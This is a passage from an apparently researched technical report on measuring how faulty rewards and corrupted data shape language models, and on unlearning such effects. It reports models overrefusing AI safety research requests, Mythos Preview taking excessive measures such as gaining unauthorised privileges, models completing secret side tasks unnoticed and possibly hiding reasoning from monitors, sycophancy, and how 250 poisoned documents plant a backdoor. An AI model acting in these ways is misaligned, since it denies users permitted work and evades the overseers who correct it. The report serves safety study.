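Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment of this kind in *RL-IF*. They follow a small change through every later training step, as unrolled differentiation does, and add a term for the change in sampling. In each later round, this term multiplies each recorded sample's gradient by how much the change would have raised or lowered that sample's log-probability. Leaving the term out gives a replay estimate.

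They tested both versions on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. They then removed subsets of the training data, retrained with newly collected later data, and used the LDS to measure how well each method ranked the effects of these removals.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
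|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Later updates and shift in later data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Adding the shift made almost no difference, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training. Data from the first round could affect sampling only in the second, so the shift had little time to build up. Both estimates also scored low, so they missed most of what determined the retrained results. A developer whose faulty reward ran for hundreds of rounds can't infer much from this test.

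Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the shift over longer runs. The part that replay misses, as a fraction of a limit on the effect of the later updates, is at most e^α × H^α − 1. Here H is the number of later rounds, and α grows with the step size, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of sampling to the parameters. After 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 8% if α is 0.01 and over 5,000% if α is 0.5. The proof also assumes that step sizes shrink in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the event, which many training recipes don't do. Liu and colleagues say that the shift need not be small in general, and leave open when it becomes dominant.

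The measured effect of a sample also depends on how much later training the developer considers. In LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing simulation, Liu and colleagues removed single samples and measured the effect over increasingly long stretches of training. Some samples that looked harmful over one round of training proved beneficial over longer stretches, and vice versa. Scoring over one round also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode.

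### Filtering out harmful episodes during training

Several methods score episodes during training and drop those that seem harmful. The papers report clear improvements, but none includes an attempt to recover the effect of a known fault.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of later data by scoring records only within the round that collected them. Their score is a TracIn-style gradient product between a record's training loss and a target that stands for the policy's expected total reward. In games, driving and walking simulations, they dropped records with negative scores and continued training. The filtered runs needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training. In the simulations, dropping random records was much worse than dropping nothing, so the scores must contain useful information. They also used the method to train GPT-Neo, a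 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. There they dropped about half of the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

Hu and colleagues' analysis of the most harmful records comes closest to the problem of a faulty reward. Training depends on an estimate of each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's usual result in that situation. In a small grid game, they compared these estimates with averages over many simulated continuations. Many of the most harmful records had an estimate with the wrong sign, so training rewarded a bad move or discouraged a good one.

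However, the same method could miss a systematic fault in the reward. Hu and colleagues build the target from the same batch of data they are scoring, with the same advantage estimates. They argue that errors in single records average out, which is plausible for random errors. But if the reward code consistently gives flattery too much reward, the target also favours flattery, and flattering replies score as helpful. The method might then drop the replies that could have counteracted the fault. Hu and colleagues also say their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, meaning that a score doesn't correspond to any stated difference between the actual model and a clean one.

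*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses a target that doesn't depend on the reward. Its method, influence-guided PPO, compares each episode's gradient with the gradient on a separate set of worked answers that people preferred. It drops episodes whose gradients point in the opposing direction and gives more weight to those that align most closely. The researchers tested it on five language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics questions. For the smallest model, accuracy on a set of school problems rose from 40.3% with standard PPO to 46.1% with influence-guided PPO. The improvement over the baselines was statistically significant in 36 of 45 comparisons. But they calculated the standard errors from five runs of each trained model, which doesn't appear to capture the variation between training runs.

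They also looked at episodes that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. These are a mild case of a faulty reward, since they were rewarded along with sound solutions. GPT-4o labelled the reasoning, and its labels matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checked cases. Among episodes with right answers, those the method dropped contained nonsense, false steps or missing steps more often than those it kept. This suggests that a trusted set of examples can help a developer find episodes that should not have been rewarded, but it doesn't show how much those episodes changed the model.

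### Searching for a planted fault

Filtering can improve training without finding the cause of a particular behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause and tested whether attribution methods could find it, using software called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal first used ten examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to associate the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up reply "QZXBT". The model was then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, about half of the replies were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". An ideal attribution method would pick out the replies that received the bonus.

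An earlier experiment with a nearly identical setup had shown that the bonus caused the behaviour. Removing the replies that earned the bonus and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing an equal number of random replies did not change this share.

Nautiyal used each method to pick as many replies as had received the bonus and measured how many of the picks were right. Random picks would be right about 9% of the time.

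| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TRAK-style | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |

The last row is a control that ranks training steps by gradient length and uses no information about "QZXBT". It did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and on two of the three seeds it beat every method that used that information. In GRPO, a group whose replies all earn the same reward produces no update. The planted bonus made rewards differ within groups, so the steps with a bonus had large gradients. All the methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but none had identified the replies that taught it "QZXBT". Among steps with non-zero gradients, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance. The test couldn't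 have shown much more, because it stored one gradient per step and so gave all the replies in a step the same score.

Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each reply separately, using new replies from a checkpoint at step 100, because the training logs had not kept the text. The measure was the chance that a method ranks a reply containing "QZXBT" above one from the same group without it, where 0.5 is guessing. By then the model produced "QZXBT" in 82% to 93% of replies, and a reply without it was simply unusual for the model. The average log-probability of the tokens, which has nothing to do with influence, therefore separated the two groups at least as well as the gradient methods did. After a correction for this, the results depended on the seed:

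| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

A developer who ran only seed 1 would conclude that direction identifies the behaviour and size doesn't, while seed 0 alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. When Nautiyal drew new replies from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the figure for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The strength of the planted behaviour also varied. At the end of the three runs, the models produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

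One signal did appear on all three seeds. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone had cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 (1 means the same direction) with a target that Nautiyal built from places where the word occurred in real replies. A target built from an artificial reply that began with "QZXBT" gave values near zero or below. Scoring single tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole replies, but this is untested for behaviours such as flattery that don't depend on one word.

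The study covers one small model, one training method and one planted word that a text search would have found immediately. It also includes only a crude stand-in for Hu and colleagues' method, which picks replies from a recent window of training. The stand-in found none of the planted replies because the bonus had ended long before. This doesn't contradict the benefits Hu and colleagues measured, since dropping unhelpful records can speed up training even if nobody knows which records caused a given behaviour. But a developer who discovers a fault long after it occurred can't rely on scores from the latest rounds to find its cause.

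### Mislabelled preferences and the reward model

If the reward comes from a reward model, the fault may lie in the human comparisons used to fit that model. The developer then has to estimate how the faulty comparisons changed the reward model and how that change affected the policy.

The first step, training the reward model, is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, so influence functions apply. Suppose 100 comparisons each pair a flattering reply with a plain one. People preferred the plain reply 60 times, but a faulty form swapped 20 of those answers, so the data records 60 preferences for flattery and 40 for the plain reply. A reward model whose only input is whether a reply is flattering would score flattering replies higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With correct labels it would score them lower by the same amount. Correcting one label changes the total gradient by 1,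 and the total curvature is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, so the influence function estimate is a change of −1/24 per label, or −0.83 for all 20. The true change is −0.81, so the estimate is off by about 3%.

Although this estimate is good, the second step can introduce a large error. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a flattering reply by e^(score difference/β). Suppose the policy starts at even odds, and the developer estimates the effect on it by extrapolating linearly from the slope at the faulty model.

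| β | Flattering replies with the wrong labels | With correct labels | Straight-line estimate for correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.7% | 84% |

The chain of estimates works when the penalty is strong but fails when it is weak. The policy has then moved so far towards flattery that its slope is almost zero, and the straight-line estimate mistakenly puts the effect of the wrong labels near zero. In this example the developer can avoid the error by putting the estimated score difference into the formula for the policy, which gives 1.4% for β = 0.1. A large model has no such formula, so the developer would have to correct the reward model and retrain the policy.

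Choosing which behaviour to measure also gets harder. A developer might measure how the wrong labels affect the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, but training pushes the policy toward the replies that score highest, and these may be rare in the comparisons or absent from them. An error that hardly changes the accuracy could still change the policy a lot. The developer could instead measure the scores of the replies that the policy wrote, but that would be replay again.

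Published work tends to cover only one half of the chain from training data through rewards to the trained model. Hu and colleagues treat the selection of preference data for reward models as a line of research separate from their own. In their experiment with toxic text, and in a similar one by Liu and colleagues, the rewards came from an already trained toxicity classifier, and neither group traced the effects back to the classifier's training data. Nautiyal also cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, so widespread in a set of preference data that they couldn't filter it out without discarding much of the data. A developer whose annotators consistently favoured flattering replies may face the same problem, because the bias would be slight and spread across thousands of comparisons, most of which look reasonable individually.

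## Partial reruns and before-and-after tests

Estimates from gradients and logs become unreliable over a long run of reinforcement learning, so a developer assessing a real model also needs experiments. Four kinds of experiment usually cost less than retraining the whole model. The developer can compare checkpoints from before and after the affected stage, rerun only that stage without the fault, rescore the logged episodes with the fault removed, or introduce the fault in increasing amounts when training a smaller model.

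### The fault in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a technical error in training whose effect the company could not state. The update assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using heavily for its own work and had released to a small set of customers. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes, the error gave reward code access to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. In some cases the reasoning also reached reward models. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, technology, engineering and mathematics problems. The same error affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

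In its update, Anthropic wrote of the error, "We do not know whether this issue significantly affects Mythos Preview's reasoning." It thought some effect was plausible on the model's ability to reason without showing it in the text and on its ability to keep secrets. It still judged that the errors it had found in its processes posed no significant safety risk for a model of this capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

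Anthropic did test the finished model. SHADE-Arena measures how often a model completes a secret side task unnoticed. In runs with long reasoning, that rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In a second test of the same kind, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or slightly below Claude Opus, depending on the setting. In a third, where the model must keep a password secret through a long conversation, it did worse than Opus 4.6. These results describe what Mythos Preview can do, but they can't show the effect of the error, because Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, its main point of comparison, with the same error.

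Redwood Research saw the disclosure as evidence that Anthropic's processes were inadequate. Anthropic had already reported a separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed reasoning text in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then. It estimated that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

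Redwood also wrote that the error significantly reduced its confidence in using the model's reasoning text to tell whether the model intends to misbehave. Redwood thinks Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but it guessed in an appendix that the accidents are not the main reason. Comparing the two companies' models can't settle this, because they differ in many other ways. Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic's argument for the model's safety did not rely much on reasoning text, and praised the company for reporting the problem.

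### Comparing checkpoints

The experiment that takes the least compute runs the same tests on the model just before and just after the affected stage. The difference includes the effects of all the training in that stage, so the developer needs some way to subtract the effect the stage would have had without the corrupted data.

One way to separate the fault's effect from that of ordinary training is to compare the affected tasks with tasks the fault didn't touch. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of replies with no written reasoning rises from 4% to 10% on the affected tasks and from 4% to 7% on the others. Ordinary training would then account for 3 points of the rise on the affected tasks and the fault for the other 3. In a comment under Redwood Research's post, a reader proposed a similar comparison, wondering whether Anthropic's models control their reasoning text differently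 on software tasks than on the three affected kinds.

The subtraction works only if the fault's effect stayed within the affected tasks. It would have failed for OpenAI's goblin mentions, which rose almost as much without the Nerdy prompt as with it. If mentions had tripled in both conditions, a developer who treated the replies without the prompt as unaffected would have seen the same relative increase in both and concluded that the reward had no effect.

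The comparison also needs a checkpoint from before the model trained on the corrupted data. In Mythos Preview the affected tasks were part of a larger mix. If they ran throughout reinforcement learning, the last clean checkpoint would be from before that stage began, and the comparison would cover nearly everything the model learned during it. The smaller Opus 4.6 error suits the method better, because comparing against a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training would exclude most of the ordinary learning.

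Later training can also hide an effect. A developer who compares only the final models may find no difference because a later stage suppressed the behaviour on the prompts it covered, even though the behaviour persists on others. Testing every saved checkpoint would show the behaviour rise and then fall.

### Rerunning the affected stage

In a stage rerun, the developer repairs the reward and restarts training from the checkpoint before the fault. The model writes new replies during that stage, whereas rescoring the logs only changes the rewards for the old replies. The developer then compares the new final model with the actual one.

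To measure the effect of a faulty reward, the developer needs to rerun the training stage with both the faulty and the repaired reward, because a rerun may also differ from the original in its software or tasks. Suppose the actual model misbehaves in 9% of tests, a rerun with the repaired reward in 6%, and a rerun with the faulty reward in 5%. Comparing the repaired rerun with the actual model suggests that the fault raised the misbehavior rate by 3 percentage points. Comparing the two reruns suggests that the fault lowered it by 1 point, and comparing the faulty rerun with the actual model suggests that something else about rerunning lowered it by 4. With one run of each kind, variation between training runs could produce any of these gaps, so the developer needs several seeds for each reward.

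How the developer repairs the fault also matters, as it did for the blurred photographs. Dropping the affected 8% of episodes would also remove the model's practice on office work and computer use, so the comparison would measure the effect of losing that practice along with the effect of the fault. Keeping the tasks but withholding the reasoning from the reward code removes only the fault.

Rerunning one stage of training does not measure effects that entered at earlier stages. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview began with supervised learning on reasoning transcripts from previous Claude models. If some of these transcripts came from models trained with the same error, the faulty and repaired reruns would both start from a model that already carried part of the effect, and that part would cancel out of the comparison. Anthropic also said that some of the supervised data based on previous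 models' transcripts had gone through filters with access to the reasoning. Rerunning only reinforcement learning would leave the filters' influence in place as well.

How much training a rerun must repeat depends on when the fault occurred. If the fault is scattered throughout reinforcement learning, the rerun repeats the whole stage, but if it is concentrated near the end, the developer could repeat only the last part, with many seeds. Such a rerun may be worth doing even if the fault affected a tiny share of episodes. Redwood Research thought the earlier Opus 4.6 error could plausibly have affected behaviour because it came so late, even though it touched fewer than one episode in 10,000.

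### Re-scoring logged episodes

Re-scoring takes much less compute because it needs no training. Redwood Research proposed a version that checks whether the reward code was exposed to the reasoning text. The developer samples episodes at random, alters only the reasoning text, and runs the reward code again. If the reward changes, the code was using text it should not have. If scores vary even when nothing is altered, the developer also scores unaltered episodes twice and checks whether altering the reasoning changes scores by more than that variation.

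A second version uses the repaired code. The developer scores each logged reply with both the faulty and the repaired reward and records the difference. This separates episodes in which the fault changed the reward from those in which it didn't. Anthropic's 8% figure may include both kinds, because it counts every episode in which the reward code had access to the reasoning. If the code in some episodes only compared the final answer with a stored answer, the reward would have been the same without that access.

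The average difference in reward can mislead under GRPO, where a bonus that every reply in a group receives cancels out. Suppose a grader that can see the reasoning adds 0.1 to the reward of one reply in a group of four. The average difference is only 0.025, but the favoured reply gains 0.075 relative to the group average and each of the others loses 0.025. The developer should compare each reply's reward relative to its group average, not its raw reward.

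Re-scoring measures how the fault changed the rewards, but not how those rewards changed the model. The logged replies also come from a model that the fault had already changed. Suppose replies with some feature made up 10% of episodes at the start, and the faulty code marked them down until only 0.1% remained. Re-scoring 1,000 early episodes would find about 100 altered rewards, while re-scoring 1,000 late ones would find about one. A developer who sampled only recent logs could wrongly conclude that the fault hardly mattered, because it had already made the affected replies rare. Samples should cover the whole run, with extra weight on its beginning.

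### How small an effect a test can detect

A test that finds no effect can't rule out a small one, and how small depends on the sample size. If a developer runs 1,000 tests for a harmful behaviour and sees none, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000, where p is the true rate. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. If people then use the model 10 million times in situations like the tests, the result is compatible with up to 30,000 harmful events. To lower the bound to one event per million uses, the developer would need about 3 million tests with no failures.

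Comparing two checkpoints is harder. If neither produces a bad event in 1,000 tests, the rate in each could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the fault could have raised it from 0.01% to 0.2% unnoticed. The table shows how many tests per checkpoint a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate before | Rate after | Tests needed per checkpoint |
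|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

These numbers leave out the spread between training runs.

Before running the test, the developer should choose the smallest effect that would matter and work out whether the budget allows enough tests to detect it. If a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would be unacceptable and the budget allows 5,000 tests, a null result is almost no evidence against such a rise. The developer could use prompts that provoke the behaviour more often, since detecting a rise from 10% to 20% on those needs only 200 tests, but would then have to argue that the change on those prompts tracks the change in ordinary use.

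### Tiny effects over a very large run

OpenAI had a similar incident, in which graders (language models that score transcripts) had access to the reasoning of models in training. In May 2026, Redwood Research, an outside organization, responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious harm was unlikely, and said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt applies to any developer who reports a null result.

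If a developer finds no measurable difference between the rewards from a grader that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, Redwood points out that this only puts a nonzero upper bound on the effect per episode. Two graders that can't see the reasoning but have slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, so a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would go unnoticed. An effect below the bound may still add up over a large training run. Redwood guessed that the run might have contained 10 trillion tokens, in which case up to 1.5 billion could have received an altered reward.

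Averages also hide effects that occur in only a few episodes. If the grader reacts to one kind of remark, and that remark appears in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the average reward barely changes. A general readability score for the model's reasoning might not change either, even if the model stopped making the remark. Redwood considered this unlikely, estimating perhaps a 3% chance that the training had led the models to leave out signs of serious misalignment.

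To turn a bound per episode into a bound on the model, Redwood assumed that the strength of an effect trades off linearly against the number of episodes. If the standard deviation in reward due to the reasoning text is one ten-thousandth of that due to everything else together, then training on N episodes would change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. A billion episodes with the weak effect would match 100,000 with the full one. The developer could then run a smaller experiment to test whether 100,000 fully affected episodes are enough to do damage.

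The assumption of linear scaling follows from how plain policy-gradient training works. Each episode changes the parameters by an amount proportional to its reward, so a bonus that is 10,000 times weaker changes them 10,000 times less, and small changes in a consistent direction add up. Redwood says it knows of no strong evidence against linear scaling, and that teams doing very large training runs probably know much more.

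Under linear exchange, a behaviour can still grow nonlinearly. For example, a model might show some behaviour in 0.1% of replies, and a faulty reward might add a small bonus each time. If p is the behaviour's current rate, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), because a rare behaviour seldom earns the bonus. The table shows the effect of this average push over a run just long enough to bring the rate to 50%.

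| Part of the run completed | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.20% |
| 75% | 0.41% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 100% | 50% |

With a bonus ten times weaker, the same table would hold for a run ten times as long, which is the same tradeoff between bonus size and run length as Redwood's. A developer who tested 1,000 replies halfway through would expect to see two cases instead of one, and might well call the fault harmless. A stage rerun that stops early to save money has the same problem.

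The pattern reverses for a behaviour that the faulty reward discourages. Each drop in the behaviour's rate slows the next drop, so most of the damage happens in the first part of the run.

Linear scaling can overstate or understate the effect of a weak bonus. It overstates the effect when training penalises distance from the starting model, because the shift then stays small however long the run lasts. By the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, a bonus of 0.001 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e^0.01, or about 1.01, and more episodes would not increase this. Linear scaling can understate the effect under Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. If a parameter receives almost no gradient from anything else, a weak push can move it nearly as fast as a strong one.

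A training run can respond to effects too small for any practical audit to detect, because training averages over every episode in the run and an audit averages over only a sample. Suppose the difference between two scorings of the same episode has a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting an average shift of 0.1 points then takes about 800 re-scored episodes, a shift of 0.01 takes about 78,000, and a shift of 0.0001 takes about 780 million.

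### Adding the fault in growing doses

In a dose experiment, the developer trains a smaller model with the fault deliberately introduced at several strengths, using a few seeds for each. If the fault is that the reward function has access to reasoning text, the doses might be 0%, 1%, 8%, 30% and 100% of episodes. The models differ only in dose and seed, so a steady change in behaviour as the dose rises is good evidence that the fault causes it.

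Unlike the other three, the experiment also checks the measurement. If the chosen test doesn't respond even when the fault affects every episode, a null result on the real model is uninformative. If it responds once the fault affects 30% of episodes or more, the developer learns roughly how strong an effect the test can detect.

The developer can't directly read off the dose for the large model. Suppose the small run has 100,000 episodes and the real one 100 million, with the fault in 8% of both. The small run then contains 8,000 faulty episodes and the real one 8 million, which is 80 times the total number of episodes in the small run. The developer can't match that number but, under Redwood's linear assumption, can match the total effect by making the fault stronger. Eight million episodes, each with one thousandth of the full-strength effect, correspond to 8,000 episodes at full strength.

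Model size may also matter in itself. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models for research and found that small modifications to its production training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. A dose experiment can provide this kind of reassuring evidence. But Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it warned that Mythos Preview is much more capable, which "significantly limits" its confidence that the finding carries over.

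Comparing successive releases with different shares of corrupted training data may not reveal the effect of the corruption. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the error affected 7.8% of episodes in Claude Opus 4.7. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that similar errors had affected roughly 0.1% in Claude Opus 4.8, yet the two models completed secret side tasks unnoticed at roughly comparable rates. Mythos Preview, with about the same share as Opus 4.7, did so much more often than either.

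This is weak evidence that the share of exposed episodes explains little of the difference between models. The releases differ in size, data and much else, and the comparison would miss an effect that Opus 4.8 inherited through transcripts from earlier models. Rates of a few per cent are also hard to compare precisely without thousands of runs.

### Why a small share can have a large effect

Corrupted data can have a large effect even when it is a small share of the training data, such as 8% or 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments that support this. The researchers trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a fixed number of poisoned documents, which were meant to plant a backdoor that ruins the model's output when a trigger appears. They measured success by the rise in perplexity,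 which is high when text is improbable, and regarded a rise of 50 as a clear success.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents, no attack succeeded. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so 250 documents made up a share of the largest model's training data about 22 times smaller than of the smallest model's, yet the attack's success did not fall as the share shrank. The backdoors also took hold at similar points in training, after the models had seen about the same number of poisoned examples, especially with 500 documents.

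This is also a dose experiment, with doses of 100, 250 and 500 documents, and it shows how wrong an extrapolation could be. A developer who tested only 100 documents would have measured no effect and might have predicted little from 250. One who tested 250 in the smallest model, and assumed the effect depended on their share of the training data, would have wrongly predicted that the same number was safe in the largest model.

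This probably depends on whether the clean data contradicts the corrupted examples. Correctly labelled cat pictures counteract the mislabelled ones, so the share of corrupted examples determines what the model learns. Clean documents that never contain the trigger have almost no effect on what the model does after it, so adding more of them doesn't dilute the effect of the corrupted ones. For any fault, a developer can check whether the clean data includes examples that contradict it. If it does, the share of corrupted examples is informative; otherwise, their number matters more.

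This evidence is limited because the poisoned documents all taught one simple response, while an accidental fault may push a model in many weak and inconsistent directions. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the poison was in pretraining text, not in rewards. The evidence therefore can't show that a faulty reward in 0.1% of episodes would do harm, only that such a small share doesn't rule harm out.

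### Narrow faults with broad effects

A fault can also change behaviour outside the tasks in which it occurred, so tests on those tasks alone are not enough. OpenAI's figures imply that responses under the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Yet a third of the mentions came from those other responses, to which the reward had never applied.

OpenAI established which reward had encouraged the creature words by comparing outputs with and without them. It did not measure how many fewer mentions a model trained without that reward would have produced, and it reports no rerun without it. The company later retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, so a drop in mentions in later models could not be attributed to any one of these changes.

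Anthropic distinguishes direct misalignment, in which the model repeats the behaviour that training rewarded once it is deployed, from emergent misalignment, in which it behaves badly in other ways in other situations. Tests built from the faulty tasks can find direct misalignment but may miss emergent misalignment, and the developer may not know which behaviours to look for. Emergent misalignment also varies between random seeds in many models, so its absence in one small model is weak evidence that another model lacks it.

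The update gives a milder example from Anthropic's own models, which had begun refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between existing training datasets, which made models refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It established the cause by showing that these features affected the refusal rate. This kind of test works on the finished model without retraining, but someone must first guess which feature to vary.

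Anthropic also relies on narrow training having broad effects when it repairs a model. After early internal use showed Mythos Preview taking excessive measures to finish tasks, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise behaviours such as gaining unauthorised privileges. It deliberately made these tasks unlike its evaluations and did not copy the settings where the problems had occurred, so it says any improvement in those settings must come from generalisation. If a few new tasks can improve behaviour in settings they don't resemble, a faulty reward in three kinds of task could worsen behaviour in settings that no one has connected with those tasks. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour in Mythos Preview's early versions through complex internal use, not through its evaluation suite.

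## Removing the influence of bad data without retraining

A developer who knows that a fault harmed a model may want to repair the model, even without a good estimate of the harm. Machine unlearning methods change a trained model to remove the effect of some of its training data. Researchers first developed many of them so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data without training a new model. Goel and colleagues introduced corrective unlearning in 2024 for data that turns out to be corrupt.

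### Deleting examples and correcting behaviour

A deletion request specifies the data to remove. The goal is a model indistinguishable from one trained without that data, and some loss of accuracy is acceptable because the data was good. With corrupted data, the developer wants the model to give correct answers, has no need to hide what it trained on, and may know only some of the bad examples. Goel and colleagues therefore judge a repair by the model's accuracy on the inputs that the fault affects, scored against the correct labels, and its accuracy on everything else. For the white patch, the affected inputs are all pictures that contain the patch, including new ones.

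*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that those examples represent. Suppose 500 training images contain a patch that makes a model answer "aeroplane", and the developer finds 10 of them. A model trained without those 10 would still learn the rule from the other 490, so perfect untraining would leave the model almost unchanged. Unlearning should produce a model that behaves as if it had seen none of the 500. The two goals coincide for an isolated error, such as one photograph of a cat labelled "chair", because no other example supports the wrong label.

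### Why retraining on the remaining data can fail

In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, retraining did not help with patched images until the developer had removed at least 80% of them, because the clean data has no images with the patch and a different label. If the developer removes 250 of the 500 patched images, the other 250 still all have the label "aeroplane". Retraining helps only when too few patched images remain for the network to learn to associate the patch with "aeroplane". With the 100 blurred photographs, by contrast, removing half of the thirty wrong labels already raises the probability of "cat" from 0.60 to 0.71.

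*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) classifies faults by discovery rate, the share of the corrupted data that the developer has found, and regularity, how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, labels swapped between two classes have medium regularity, and patched images have high regularity. If the developer misses some random wrong labels, the damage is mostly limited to those examples, but a few missed patched images can teach the model a rule that applies to every new picture with the patch.

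### How each method changes the model

The simplest repair continues training on the data that remains after the developer removes the known bad examples:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient on the remaining data

Further training on clean data relies on the tendency of networks to forget what they no longer see, but it may not affect the part of the model that the bad data changed. Suppose a classifier has learned from corrupted data to associate a patch with aeroplanes, and its score for "aeroplane" is a × (evidence in the picture) + b × (1 if the patch is present, 0 if not). The gradient for b is the model's error multiplied by that 1 or 0, so it is zero for every picture without the patch, and training on clean pictures never changes b. A real network doesn't store the patch in one weight, so clean training may disturb the learned association somewhat, but the problem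 is similar.

Another method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the known bad examples:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient on the known bad examples

In the earlier example, a fault changed five of 100 numbers from 0 to 10, which raised the mean from 0 to 0.5. Gradient ascent on the five bad numbers with a step size of 0.05 moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.025, then to −0.47 and −1.00. The steps keep growing because the loss has no upper limit, so the developer has to stop at the right moment. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces this problem by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original and making the updates weaker as the two diverge. SCRUB alternates between moving the model's outputs away from the original's on the bad examples and towards them on the rest.

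The influence formula can set the size and direction of the correction. In the example with the 100 numbers, a single correction moves the mean to 0.025, or to exactly 0 if the developer knows the correct values. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) applies such corrections to an image classifier after an attack that swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cat and truck. The corrections improved accuracy, but no method in the comparison fully removed the attack's effect.

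Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter most for the bad data. For each parameter, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that parameter, first on the known bad examples and then on the rest, and divides the first estimate by the second. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, SSD divides the parameter by a number proportional to the ratio. For example, if that number is a tenth of the ratio, a parameter of 0.4 with a ratio of 800 shrinks to 0.005. SSD suits the weight b, which matters a lot for patched pictures and not at all for others. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) builds on SSD for cases where the developer has found only some of the poison. It shrinks more and more parameters until the model stops giving the attacker's label to most of the known bad examples.

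The method that Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) call SAP, for scaled activation projection, needs no list of bad examples. It works as follows:

1. Select the 1,000 training examples with the lowest loss and treat them as correctly labelled.
2. Run them through the network and record the inputs to each layer.
3. Find the main directions in which these inputs vary, and the share s of the total variation that each direction accounts for.
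4. Multiply the layer's weights by a matrix that scales each direction by αs/((α − 1)s + 1), where α is a setting.

With α = 30,000, which worked well in tests, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation keeps 99.7% of its strength, while one that accounts for a millionth keeps about 3%. The idea is that the network used these minor directions to memorise wrong labels. However, a model that has learned a consistent error also has a low loss on the examples containing that error, so SAP might treat patched images as trustworthy.

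REM assumes that undiscovered bad examples will teach the fault again, and tries to control where in the network that happens:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to each layer.
2. Use NPO to raise the original network's loss on the known bad examples until its accuracy on their wrong labels falls below a threshold. This also damages its other answers.
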